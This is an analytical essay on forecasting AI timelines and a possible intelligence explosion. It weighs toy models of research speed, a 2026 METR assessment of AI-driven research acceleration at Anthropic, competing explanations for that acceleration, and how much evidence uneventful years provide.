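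The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* offers two replies for the short-timeline side. The first is that more efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. The second is that over the past decade training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments near the largest scale, yet progress didn't slow. The second reply is stronger because, as Chan and colleagues note, efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion, so they don't help if experiments have to keep pace with training runs.

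**Diminishing returns.** As researchers use up the easy ideas, each further improvement takes more work. The usual measure is r, the returns to research effort. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1, because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and slows when r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, with no other bottleneck, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

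The estimates are very uncertain, and for two of the three areas the 90% interval includes values well below 1. They also come from a period when computing power was growing fast, and some methods work well only at large scale. The transformer, for example, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. If a company had to rely on a fixed stock of chips, r might be lower than these estimates. On the other hand, most of the estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training.

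*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the strength of the whole loop by multiplying the strengths of its links. It measures AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By the paper's very rough calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has made it about 9% more productive, so the loop has been roughly 60% as strong as needed, and it seems to be getting stronger.

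### A toy model

A simple formula shows why these disagreements have had so little effect on near-term forecasts. Let the labour multiplier be the amount of research labour a company has with AI's help, divided by what it would have without it. Suppose that

research speed = (labour multiplier)^a,

where a is 0.3 for someone who expects chips and human judgement to hold research back, and 0.6 for someone who expects extra labour to count for more. The last column of the table assumes an observer who knows the labour multiplier and can measure research speed with a typical error of about 30%.

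| Labour multiplier | Speed if a = 0.3 | Speed if a = 0.6 | Expected evidence from one measurement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.28 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 16 | 15 |

With 1.5 times the labour, a year of research would yield between 13.5 and 15.5 months' worth of progress at the old rate. Progress in the field is too hard to measure for anyone to reliably detect that two-month difference. With ten times the labour, a year would yield either two years' worth or four, and one measurement would on average move an onlooker from even odds between those two outcomes to beyond 10 to 1. Research could reach that point well before AGI, while people are still directing it.

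The gap widens faster if AI progress feeds back into the speed of research. Suppose the labour multiplier starts at 1.5 and doubles each time research makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. After six months, research would run at 1.3 times its old speed on one view and 1.7 times on the other. After eighteen months, it would run at 1.7 and 6.2 times its old speed. Two people who could hardly have found anything to bet on at the start would by then disagree widely about how fast research was moving.

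An observer who doesn't know the labour multiplier can't tell which view is right from the speed of research alone. A fourfold speed-up is equally consistent with ten times the labour and a = 0.6, or a hundred times the labour and a = 0.3.

### What the toy model leaves out

The formula has no ceiling, so enough labour can always produce any speed. Economists often use a different formula, in which scarce chips can impose a limit. With computing power fixed at 1 and both inputs given equal weight, it is

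research speed = (0.5 + 0.5 × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ measures how easily labour can replace computing power. When ρ is negative, even unlimited labour can't push the speed past a certain point.

| Value of ρ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 100,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 5.5 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 316 | none |

Researchers at Epoch AI had cited a value of −0.4, taken from American manufacturing, as a reason to expect an explosion to fizzle out. The essay on compute bottlenecks argues that the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. Factory studies cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. The essay still gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute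 100,000-fold within a year.

A reader of the essay objected to the formula itself. If the whole AI industry had been one slow employee, Bob, with today's chips, a ρ of about −0.4 would imply that no amount of extra talent could make progress more than a few times faster than Bob's, which is clearly false. The ceiling on the speed-up depends on the starting balance of labour and chips, and nobody knows whether AI companies are now shorter of labour or of chips.

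A tenfold increase in labour would separate someone who thinks a is 0.3 from someone who thinks it is 0.6. It would barely separate someone who expects a hard ceiling from someone who expects none, because the speeds they predict, 2.4 and 3.2, are too close together. The essay finds that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give broadly similar predictions until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, by which time the explosion would be well under way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise treats the point at which such frictions begin to matter as unknown.

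The toy model also treats a as constant. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI improves, so a bottleneck that looks severe now could later ease. It could also tighten if AI progresses in the "growth spurts" that Cunningham and colleagues expect, rapidly improving the parts of model-building that are easy to check and then being held up by the rest. Finally, AI in the toy model has only one kind of ability. Real AI might get much better at AI research without getting much better at other jobs, in which case long-timeline forecasters could still be right about the wider economy despite having been wrong about AI research.

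### From assumptions to dates

The AI Futures Project has built many of these considerations into a computer model that converts a forecaster's assumptions into dates. As the AI Futures Project explains, the model has three stages:

1. **Coding.** AI improves until it is an Automated Coder, able to replace a leading company's entire coding staff.
2. **Research taste.** AI gets better at choosing experiments and learning from them, until a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) matches the best human researcher and makes the rest of the staff unnecessary.
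3. **Self-improvement.** AI does all the research, and progress either accelerates or runs into diminishing returns and a shortage of chips.

The forecaster chooses values for inputs such as how fast computing power grows and how quickly ideas get harder to find. The program then simulates many possible futures, each with different values.

The model originally predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's "time horizon", the length of coding task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But nobody knew what length would be enough, and Kokotajlo wondered whether it was a month or 100 years. Forecasters also disagreed about whether the trend would bend upwards. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the setting for this alone could move the Automated Coder's arrival from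 2028 to 2049.

Kokotajlo had said in December 2025 that he would much rather extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers, if only he had the data. By August 2026 he and his colleagues thought they had enough to try. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple version in which the gain from AI, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

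5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months,

or until May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time shows which of them matter:

| Estimate changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 32 needed, not 20 | September 2028 |
| Uplift already 4, as in a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Uplift only 1.04, the lowest figure Kokotajlo took seriously | May 2030 |
| Gain doubles every 10 months, not 5 | March 2030 |

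The choice of finishing line, which caused so much trouble with time horizons, now makes a difference of only four months. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the present, and better measurements could reduce it. This helps anyone looking for an observation that would separate two forecasters, because the forecasters can at least argue about a number that exists today.

The full model combines uplift with time horizons and AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

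Their overall forecasts, which assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, still differ a great deal:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three use the same model and begin within five months of one another, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart.

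What happens after the Automated Coder is harder to predict. With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, improvements in research taste alone would not cause an explosion, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got faster instead. The August version made very fast takeoffs less likely by accounting for the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from better methods. Kokotajlo had written in December that he trusted the model less on takeoff than on dates. He expected little evidence about takeoff within a year, and thought disputes over how to model it mattered more than the value of any particular setting.

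### The workshop on AI building AI

The participants in the July 2025 workshop that led to the joint statement by *AI 2027*'s authors and their critics had come to much the same conclusion. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, had invited them to discuss the automation of AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that people often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed:

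- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the research, and faster progress soon removes whatever bottlenecks remain.
- **Fizzle.** AI does a growing share, but each advance costs so much more than the last that progress levels off.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI speeds up some tasks, such as coding, and the tasks it can't do set the pace. The name comes from a rule about the limits of speeding up one part of a computer system.
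- **Expanding pie.** As AI takes over old tasks, researchers keep finding that progress requires new ones that only people can do.

All four are consistent with AI writing a growing share of a company's code over the next year, so that trend can't be used to distinguish between them. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data "may be insufficient to resolve conflicting perspectives", because each side's assumptions let it explain away evidence that doesn't fit its view. If AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects fast progress can blame poor software tools and predict rapid improvement once they are fixed. If AI automates more research tasks, someone who expects slow progress can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, and that the next obstacle is getting closer.

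The participants still thought it worth collecting better data, and they proposed several indicators. If researchers kept having to take on new kinds of work as AI took over the old ones, that would support the expanding pie view. The share of computing power that a company gives to AI-designed experiments would show how much its leaders trust AI's research taste. Benchmarks that test how well AI sets research strategy would be more informative, but Toner and colleagues knew of none. They also warned that AI might show little progress on such work until shortly before full automation.

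Their pessimism partly reflects the date. In July 2025 AI added little to research labour, and in the toy model almost no measurement is informative at that stage. Suppose a company's research labour later multiplied tenfold. If its research went only twice as fast, people who expected an explosion would find that hard to explain, as would believers in tight bottlenecks if it went four times as fast. Either group could still explain the result away, but only by giving up some of its earlier predictions. Much of the necessary data is inside the companies, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public figures on how much the companies spend on running AI for research.

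### Automation and acceleration

In the mid-1960s the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any human could design better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree that this is certain. AI could do all the research at a company while diminishing returns or a shortage of chips kept progress at an ordinary pace. Progress could also speed up without full automation, or because a company had bought more chips. An observer therefore needs to know the AI-attributable speed-up, which is how many times faster progress runs because AI helps with the research.

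So when research will be automated and whether progress will then accelerate are separate questions, and a forecast of an explosion combines the answers to both. Suppose Anna gives a 70% chance that AI research will be automated within three years, and a 70% chance that an explosion will follow if it is. Her overall probability of an explosion is 49%. Ben's is 20%, roughly the figure Erdil gave in his debate with Kokotajlo, but Ben could have reached it in two ways:

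| Ben's reason for doubt | Chance of automation | Chance of an explosion if automated | Bits for Anna if research is automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation is far off | 25% | 80% | 1.5 |
| Automation won't bring an explosion | 67% | 30% | 0.1 |

If Ben mainly doubts that automation is close, its arrival would be good evidence for Anna's view, and they would then roughly agree about what comes next. If he mainly doubts that an explosion would follow, he expected automation almost as much as she did, so its arrival would be little evidence against his view. They would still put the chance of an explosion at 70% and 30%. To separate their views, they would then need to watch whether research at the automated company kept getting faster without a matching increase in chips.

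## The 2026 assessment of research speed at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, staff from METR worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI research there was speeding up, and how much of any change was due to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gave the public a rough figure for the speed-up due to AI. Newman had doubted that outsiders would be able to see such a figure. Within days, several forecasters moved their dates earlier. It is hard to tell whose view of AI the figure supports, because few people had written down what they expected and Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence.

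### What METR measured

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked on the assessment for eleven weeks with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens that METR used mostly for data analysis.

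The evaluators did not ask to try unreleased models, but they saw the models' scores and the dates when most employees could first use them. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that those dates are useful because a model can help build its successor while the public still has the previous generation.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

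The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability by finding the values that best fit all the scores. This puts models evaluated on different benchmarks on a single scale, much as chess ratings do for players who have never played each other.

| METR's analysis of the index | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
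|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. It offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

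METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls of staff, the average estimate was that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

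Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The cuts included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

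### Earlier attempts to measure the speed-up

METR had spent much of 2026 learning how hard this is to measure from outside. The cleanest method is to give programmers tasks, allow AI on a random selection of them, and compare the times. Using data from early 2025, METR had found that AI made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. It started a larger experiment in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that by February 2026 many developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would tend to understate AI's effect.

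Asking people is easier but less reliable. In a May survey by METR (2026), participants estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave some of the lowest answers. That month METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged its evidence on automated research inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no.

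In July, METR's Thomas Kwa tried to infer the effect from output. Anthropic had reported that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output if the code was of similar quality. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

The autumn assessment improved on all of these because it was based directly on how fast the models were getting better. It still required separating AI's contribution from everything else that had changed, and the 80% figure is a judgement.

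### An unlikely result for both sides

Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings implied an AI-attributable speed-up of 1.7, which is roughly the result of crediting AI with 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9. The figure surprised them. Less than three months earlier, they had published forecasts from their computer model, and even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, had given a speed-up that large by November 2026 less than a 4% chance.

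They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of SAR arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They said METR's assessment was the largest single reason for the change.

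The result could favor the short-timeline model even though the short-timeline side gave it less than a 4% chance, because the likelihood ratio also depends on the probability a long-timeline model would have given it. Nobody seems to have published that probability. Suppose Anna's median forecast was that AI would be speeding up progress by 20% in November 2026, and she gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of 70% or more. Ben's median was 10%. If both forecasts were lognormal with the same proportional uncertainty, Ben would have given about a 0.3% chance to a speed-up that large. The result would then provide 3.7 bits of evidence for Anna's view.

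But Ben might have been much less certain. If his distribution was about 1.7 times as wide as Anna's on a logarithmic scale, he would have given the result a probability of about 5%, slightly more than she did. Long-timeline forecasters often have wide distributions, as Erdil did in 2023.

METR could also be wrong. The last column of the table assumes that METR had a 5% chance of reporting a speed-up this large if the true one was smaller, and a 100% chance if it was real.

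| Ben's probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 (Anna's is 4%) | Bits for Anna if the speed-up is certain | Bits for Anna if METR may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 2% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 5% | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Even a modest chance of error removes most of the evidence for one view over the other, because both forecasters would have considered a mistaken report about as likely as a real speed-up, or more likely. On these assumptions, METR's assessment provides less than 1 bit of evidence for the short-timeline view. It can still justify a large change in both forecasts, because Anna and Ben each gave some probability to futures in which AI was already speeding up research a lot, and each should now give those futures more weight. Both medians could move years earlier without either forecaster learning whose model was better.

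Anyone who had believed Anthropic's own statements would have done better than Anna or Ben. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI news, made only a minor change to his forecast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, when it released its Opus 5.5 model. Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and METR's own team had not expected much acceleration. Mowshowitz thought that anyone making a major change now must have made a mistake before. If he had recorded a 40% chance of this result beforehand, it would have favored him over Anna by 3.3 bits, before allowing for METR's possible error.

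### From a surprise to a date

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the 1.7 into a forecast:

| Method | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
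| Keep only the full model's simulations that have a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The earliest date rests on the weakest reasoning. Even in the fastest version of the model, fewer than 4% of simulations had reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November, so the method relies on the model's predictions of what follows a rare outcome. A model that was so wrong about November could also be wrong about February. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates became later. The simpler extrapolations depend less on the model, and they still mostly point to the second half of 2027.

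Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, called it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done:

1. AI gets better through larger training runs and through better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
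2. Finding better methods takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have grown by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers are also using up the easy ideas faster, so by now they may need about 10 times the labour to keep up the new pace.

Cotra noted that this was surprisingly close to the figure of 12 times from the Slack polls. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

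Even a tenfold increase in labour would not clearly support the view that an explosion is coming. In the toy model of the previous section, a was 0.3 if chips and human judgement hold research back and 0.6 if extra labour counts for more. A speed-up of 1.7 from 12 times the labour would imply that a is about 0.2. If AI has only doubled the labour, as some answers in METR's May survey suggest, the same speed-up implies that a is nearly 0.8. Both figures are probably somewhat low, because the toy model ignores the contribution of larger training runs. METR's result therefore doesn't settle how much research would speed up if labour grew another tenfold.

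### Dates and explosions

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought whose earlier model had influenced Erdil and Cotra, separated the two conclusions more carefully. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made a strong update towards AI research being automated soon, and a moderate one towards an intelligence explosion following. He went through the feedback loop one link at a time:

- **Better AI supplies more research labour.** This link looked much stronger than he had thought, since two years' worth of ordinary progress had apparently produced a great deal of extra labour.
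- **More labour adds to total research effort.** He made only a small update here. Progress had doubled without training compute growing any faster, which counts against the view that extra labour hardly helps without extra chips. He found a milder view more plausible, in which a shortage of chips eventually caps progress at several times today's pace, and current data can't test that.
- **More research effort produces better AI.** This looked a bit stronger, because some of the progress in late 2025 seemed to have come more easily than expected.

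Davidson noticed that doubting one link could strengthen the case for another. If someone thinks AI contributed little to the faster progress, and hiring and other inputs didn't speed up either, they should conclude that research effort is producing more progress than they had thought. He was less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seemed to be, and thought either outcome was still possible.

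His distinction also fits the two versions of Ben in the previous section. METR's findings should change Ben's mind a lot if he doubted that automation was close, but they give him little reason to change it if he doubted that an explosion would follow. Erdil's position resembled the second version. In late November, three weeks after METR published, he still gave only about a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029.

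Dwarkesh Patel's forecast changed further, from superintelligence being at least most of a decade away, as he would have said earlier in the year, to superintelligence by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) also expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months. He cites METR's assessment and figures from two companies. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 in one summer. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February.

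His more important reason was AI's progress in mathematics, where it had gone from failing at school contests to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. Patel concedes that AI is better at proving things than at asking profound new questions. He thinks this matters less in AI research, because companies mainly want methods that work and rarely need new theory. The analogy is reasonable for the parts of research where a quick experiment gives a clear answer. It is weaker for choosing which expensive experiments to run, where sceptics expect people to remain necessary.

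Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took the rarer step of stating in advance what would change its author's timelines. Anthropic had suggested that its Mythos model made staff four times as productive. The author thought it very unlikely that AI was really as useful as having everyone work four times as fast, but promised to shorten their timelines radically if they came to believe it. Cotra's estimate of about 10 would easily exceed that threshold, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm it. METR estimated the overall pace of progress, which is a different quantity from the one in the promise.

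### Other explanations for the acceleration

Some readers accepted that Anthropic had sped up but doubted that AI was the cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's models had shown a similar break in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and its scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast. Nobody attributed that change to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no break in 2024 but had one of about the same size in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic might have been getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. If AI had caused a separate acceleration, frontier companies should have sped up twice, but each seemed to have done so only once.

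This is a serious objection, and METR partly agrees with it, since METR also thought that other factors mattered a lot in late 2025. METR claims that AI explains why progress is still fast a year later. Its reasons are redacted, so a reader who prefers nostalgebraist's explanation has little public evidence to weigh against it.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in several ways. The user expected that Mythos had caused a one-off jump in scores, then a moderate acceleration as staff used it. A jump plus a trend 1.63 times as steep as before matched the data quite well. dprkay's best guess was a speed-up of about 1.5 times for much of 2026, reaching 2 times only recently. They also noted that two of the eleven researchers METR quoted had mentioned hiring, and that a third favoured an interpretation that the public version redacts, describing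 it only as a non-AI factor.

Mowshowitz acknowledges that, from the public models alone, someone could reasonably argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. The unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely.

### Pretraining loss and tests of judgement

Two other, conflicting kinds of evidence appeared later in November. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. This loss measures how well a model predicts unseen text before it gets any further training. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

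There is a more ordinary explanation for this sharp break than AI-driven research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so when it solved the problem, two years of human research and a stock of unused computing power took effect together. An OpenAI executive had described the model released around the time of the break as the product of two years of research. By this account, the slow period before 2026 was the unusual one. gw did not claim that this was definitely true, only that METR should have tested it.

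Indexes built from benchmark scores show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which loss doesn't capture. A day earlier Anthropic had published its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to do things like write code and solve science problems. An acceleration from reinforcement learning would raise benchmark scores but hardly show up in loss.

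In November METR also published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The team added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the suite behind METR's time-horizon graph. AI kept improving exponentially on some tasks but was weaker at those requiring judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the team asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

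*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that the time horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, and a plausible systematic error could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So forecasters can agree on how fast AI is improving at these tasks and still disagree about the level it has reached.

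### Betting on private evidence

The 2021 search failed partly because the informative events came too late. By 2026 some of these events had happened, but inside companies. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa recounts that the confidential version was less definite, and that METR used it to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator. The public statement was technically accurate, but readers had no way to tell whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Two outsiders who had bet on whether the models would cross that threshold by August could not have settled the bet.

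Private information also makes it harder to arrange a bet. If an Anthropic researcher who has read the redacted forecasts offered a fair-looking wager on next year's progress, an outsider should wonder why the researcher wanted that side of it. Sensible outsiders would therefore avoid betting against the people who know most. Outsiders can still bet with one another, but they would be arguing over figures the companies already have.

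The two sides could agree to let METR settle the question, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its question about whether AI could evade being shut down. METR would need similar access again and permission to publish the number. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access, and that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. Neither point shows that METR's conclusions are wrong, but the losing side would cite both to dispute the result. A question could also easily go unanswered, as happened when Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

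Companies have released some of this data voluntarily, including the loss curves and Anthropic's figures on automation. They choose what to publish and when, so forecasters have to allow for unpublished measures that might support the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. A simpler remedy for bettors would be for companies to commit to publishing the same few numbers every quarter, whatever the results.

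### Measurements that could differ in 2027

The rival explanations of 2026 do imply different results for the next year, although their proponents have mostly not attached probabilities to them:

| Measurement | If AI is driving a compounding acceleration | If 2026 was mostly catching up or a one-off gain |
|---|---|---|
| AI-attributable speed-up, assessed again | Well above 1.7 | About 1.7 or lower |
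| Anthropic's scores on the index | The trend steepens again | The trend stays at its new slope or flattens |
| OpenAI's scores on the index | A second break, like the one in 2024 | No second break |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Keeps falling at least as fast | Falls more slowly once the delayed gains run out |
| AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff find useful | A growing number | Still few or none |

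Repeating the assessment at Anthropic would probably be the most informative. Lifland and colleagues considered a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. The gain over normal progress would then have grown from 0.2 to 0.7, or 3.5 times in six months. If it grew by the same factor again, the speed-up would be about 3.5 by May 2027, while someone who expects no further acceleration would predict 1.7. With a typical measurement error of 30%, one assessment would provide an expected 4 bits of evidence, enough to move an onlooker from even odds to beyond 10 to 1. Real forecasters on both sides would allow for a range of outcomes, which would reduce the expected evidence.

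The share of research that Claude leads would be a poor substitute for a measure of research speed. That share is rising quickly and may well pass half in 2027, but someone who expects automation without an intelligence explosion would predict that too. They would disagree with Davidson or Kokotajlo about whether progress would keep accelerating as the share rose, while the supply of chips grew no faster than before.

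METR's tests of judgement have a practical advantage over the other measurements. METR ran them on public models, so it can repeat them without any company's permission and publish everything it finds. If AI began designing evaluations that METR's researchers wanted to use, that should surprise Kapoor more than Kokotajlo. If public models kept failing, the result would be harder to interpret, because the companies' internal models might already have passed.

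## How little a year without AGI shifts a forecast

METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to assess the company's research, but anyone can see when a year ends without AGI. People who doubt short timelines often point to such years and rightly count them as evidence. How much each year counts depends on the probability forecasters had given to AGI arriving that year.

### What one uneventful year changes

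Suppose a forecaster gave AGI a probability p of arriving this year, and it didn't arrive. If she has learned nothing else, she should divide the probability of every later year by 1 − p, so that the total is 100% again. Each later year becomes more likely, but AGI by any fixed date becomes less likely. If she had given a probability F to AGI by that date, she should now give it

(F − p) ÷ (1 − p).

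The table applies this to someone who had put the chance of AGI arriving at 4% for a particular later year and 60% for the ten years starting this year.

| Probability given to this year | Later years multiplied by | The later year that had 4% | The ten-year period that had 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 4.1% | 59% |
| 10% | 1.11 | 4.4% | 56% |
| 50% | 2 | 8% | 20% |

To see what such years add to a dispute, suppose Anna and Ben each expect the chance of AGI to be the same every year. Anna's median is 5 years away, which implies a yearly chance of 12.9%. Ben's is 30 years away, which implies 2.3%. Anna gives t years without AGI a probability of 2^(−t/5), and Ben gives them 2^(−t/30), so each uneventful year provides

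1/5 − 1/30 = 1/6 of a bit

of evidence for Ben's view.

| Years without AGI | Bits for Ben's view | Onlooker's probability that Ben is right, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 64% |
| 10 | 1.67 | 76% |
| 20 | 3.33 | 91% |

An onlooker would need about 20 years without AGI to move from even odds to 10 to 1 in favor of Ben's view. Even if Ben were certain that AGI would never come, each year without it would provide only a fifth of a bit of evidence against Anna's view, and the onlooker would still need nearly 17 years. If AGI arrived in the first year, it would provide 2.5 bits for Anna's view, as much as 15 years without AGI provide for Ben's.

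### Dates that keep receding

Anna's median date moves back by a year for every year without AGI, and this is not a mistake. Her median is now 2031, and if AGI hasn't arrived by that year, her median will be 2036. Similarly, someone rolling a die waits six rolls on average for a six, and after ten failures the average wait is still six more rolls.

The onlooker's date should recede even faster. If she gives Anna's and Ben's views equal weight, her median is about 11 years away. After five years without AGI, she gives Ben's view more weight, and her median is then 15 years away. Her date has moved nine years later over those five years, although she has reasoned correctly throughout.

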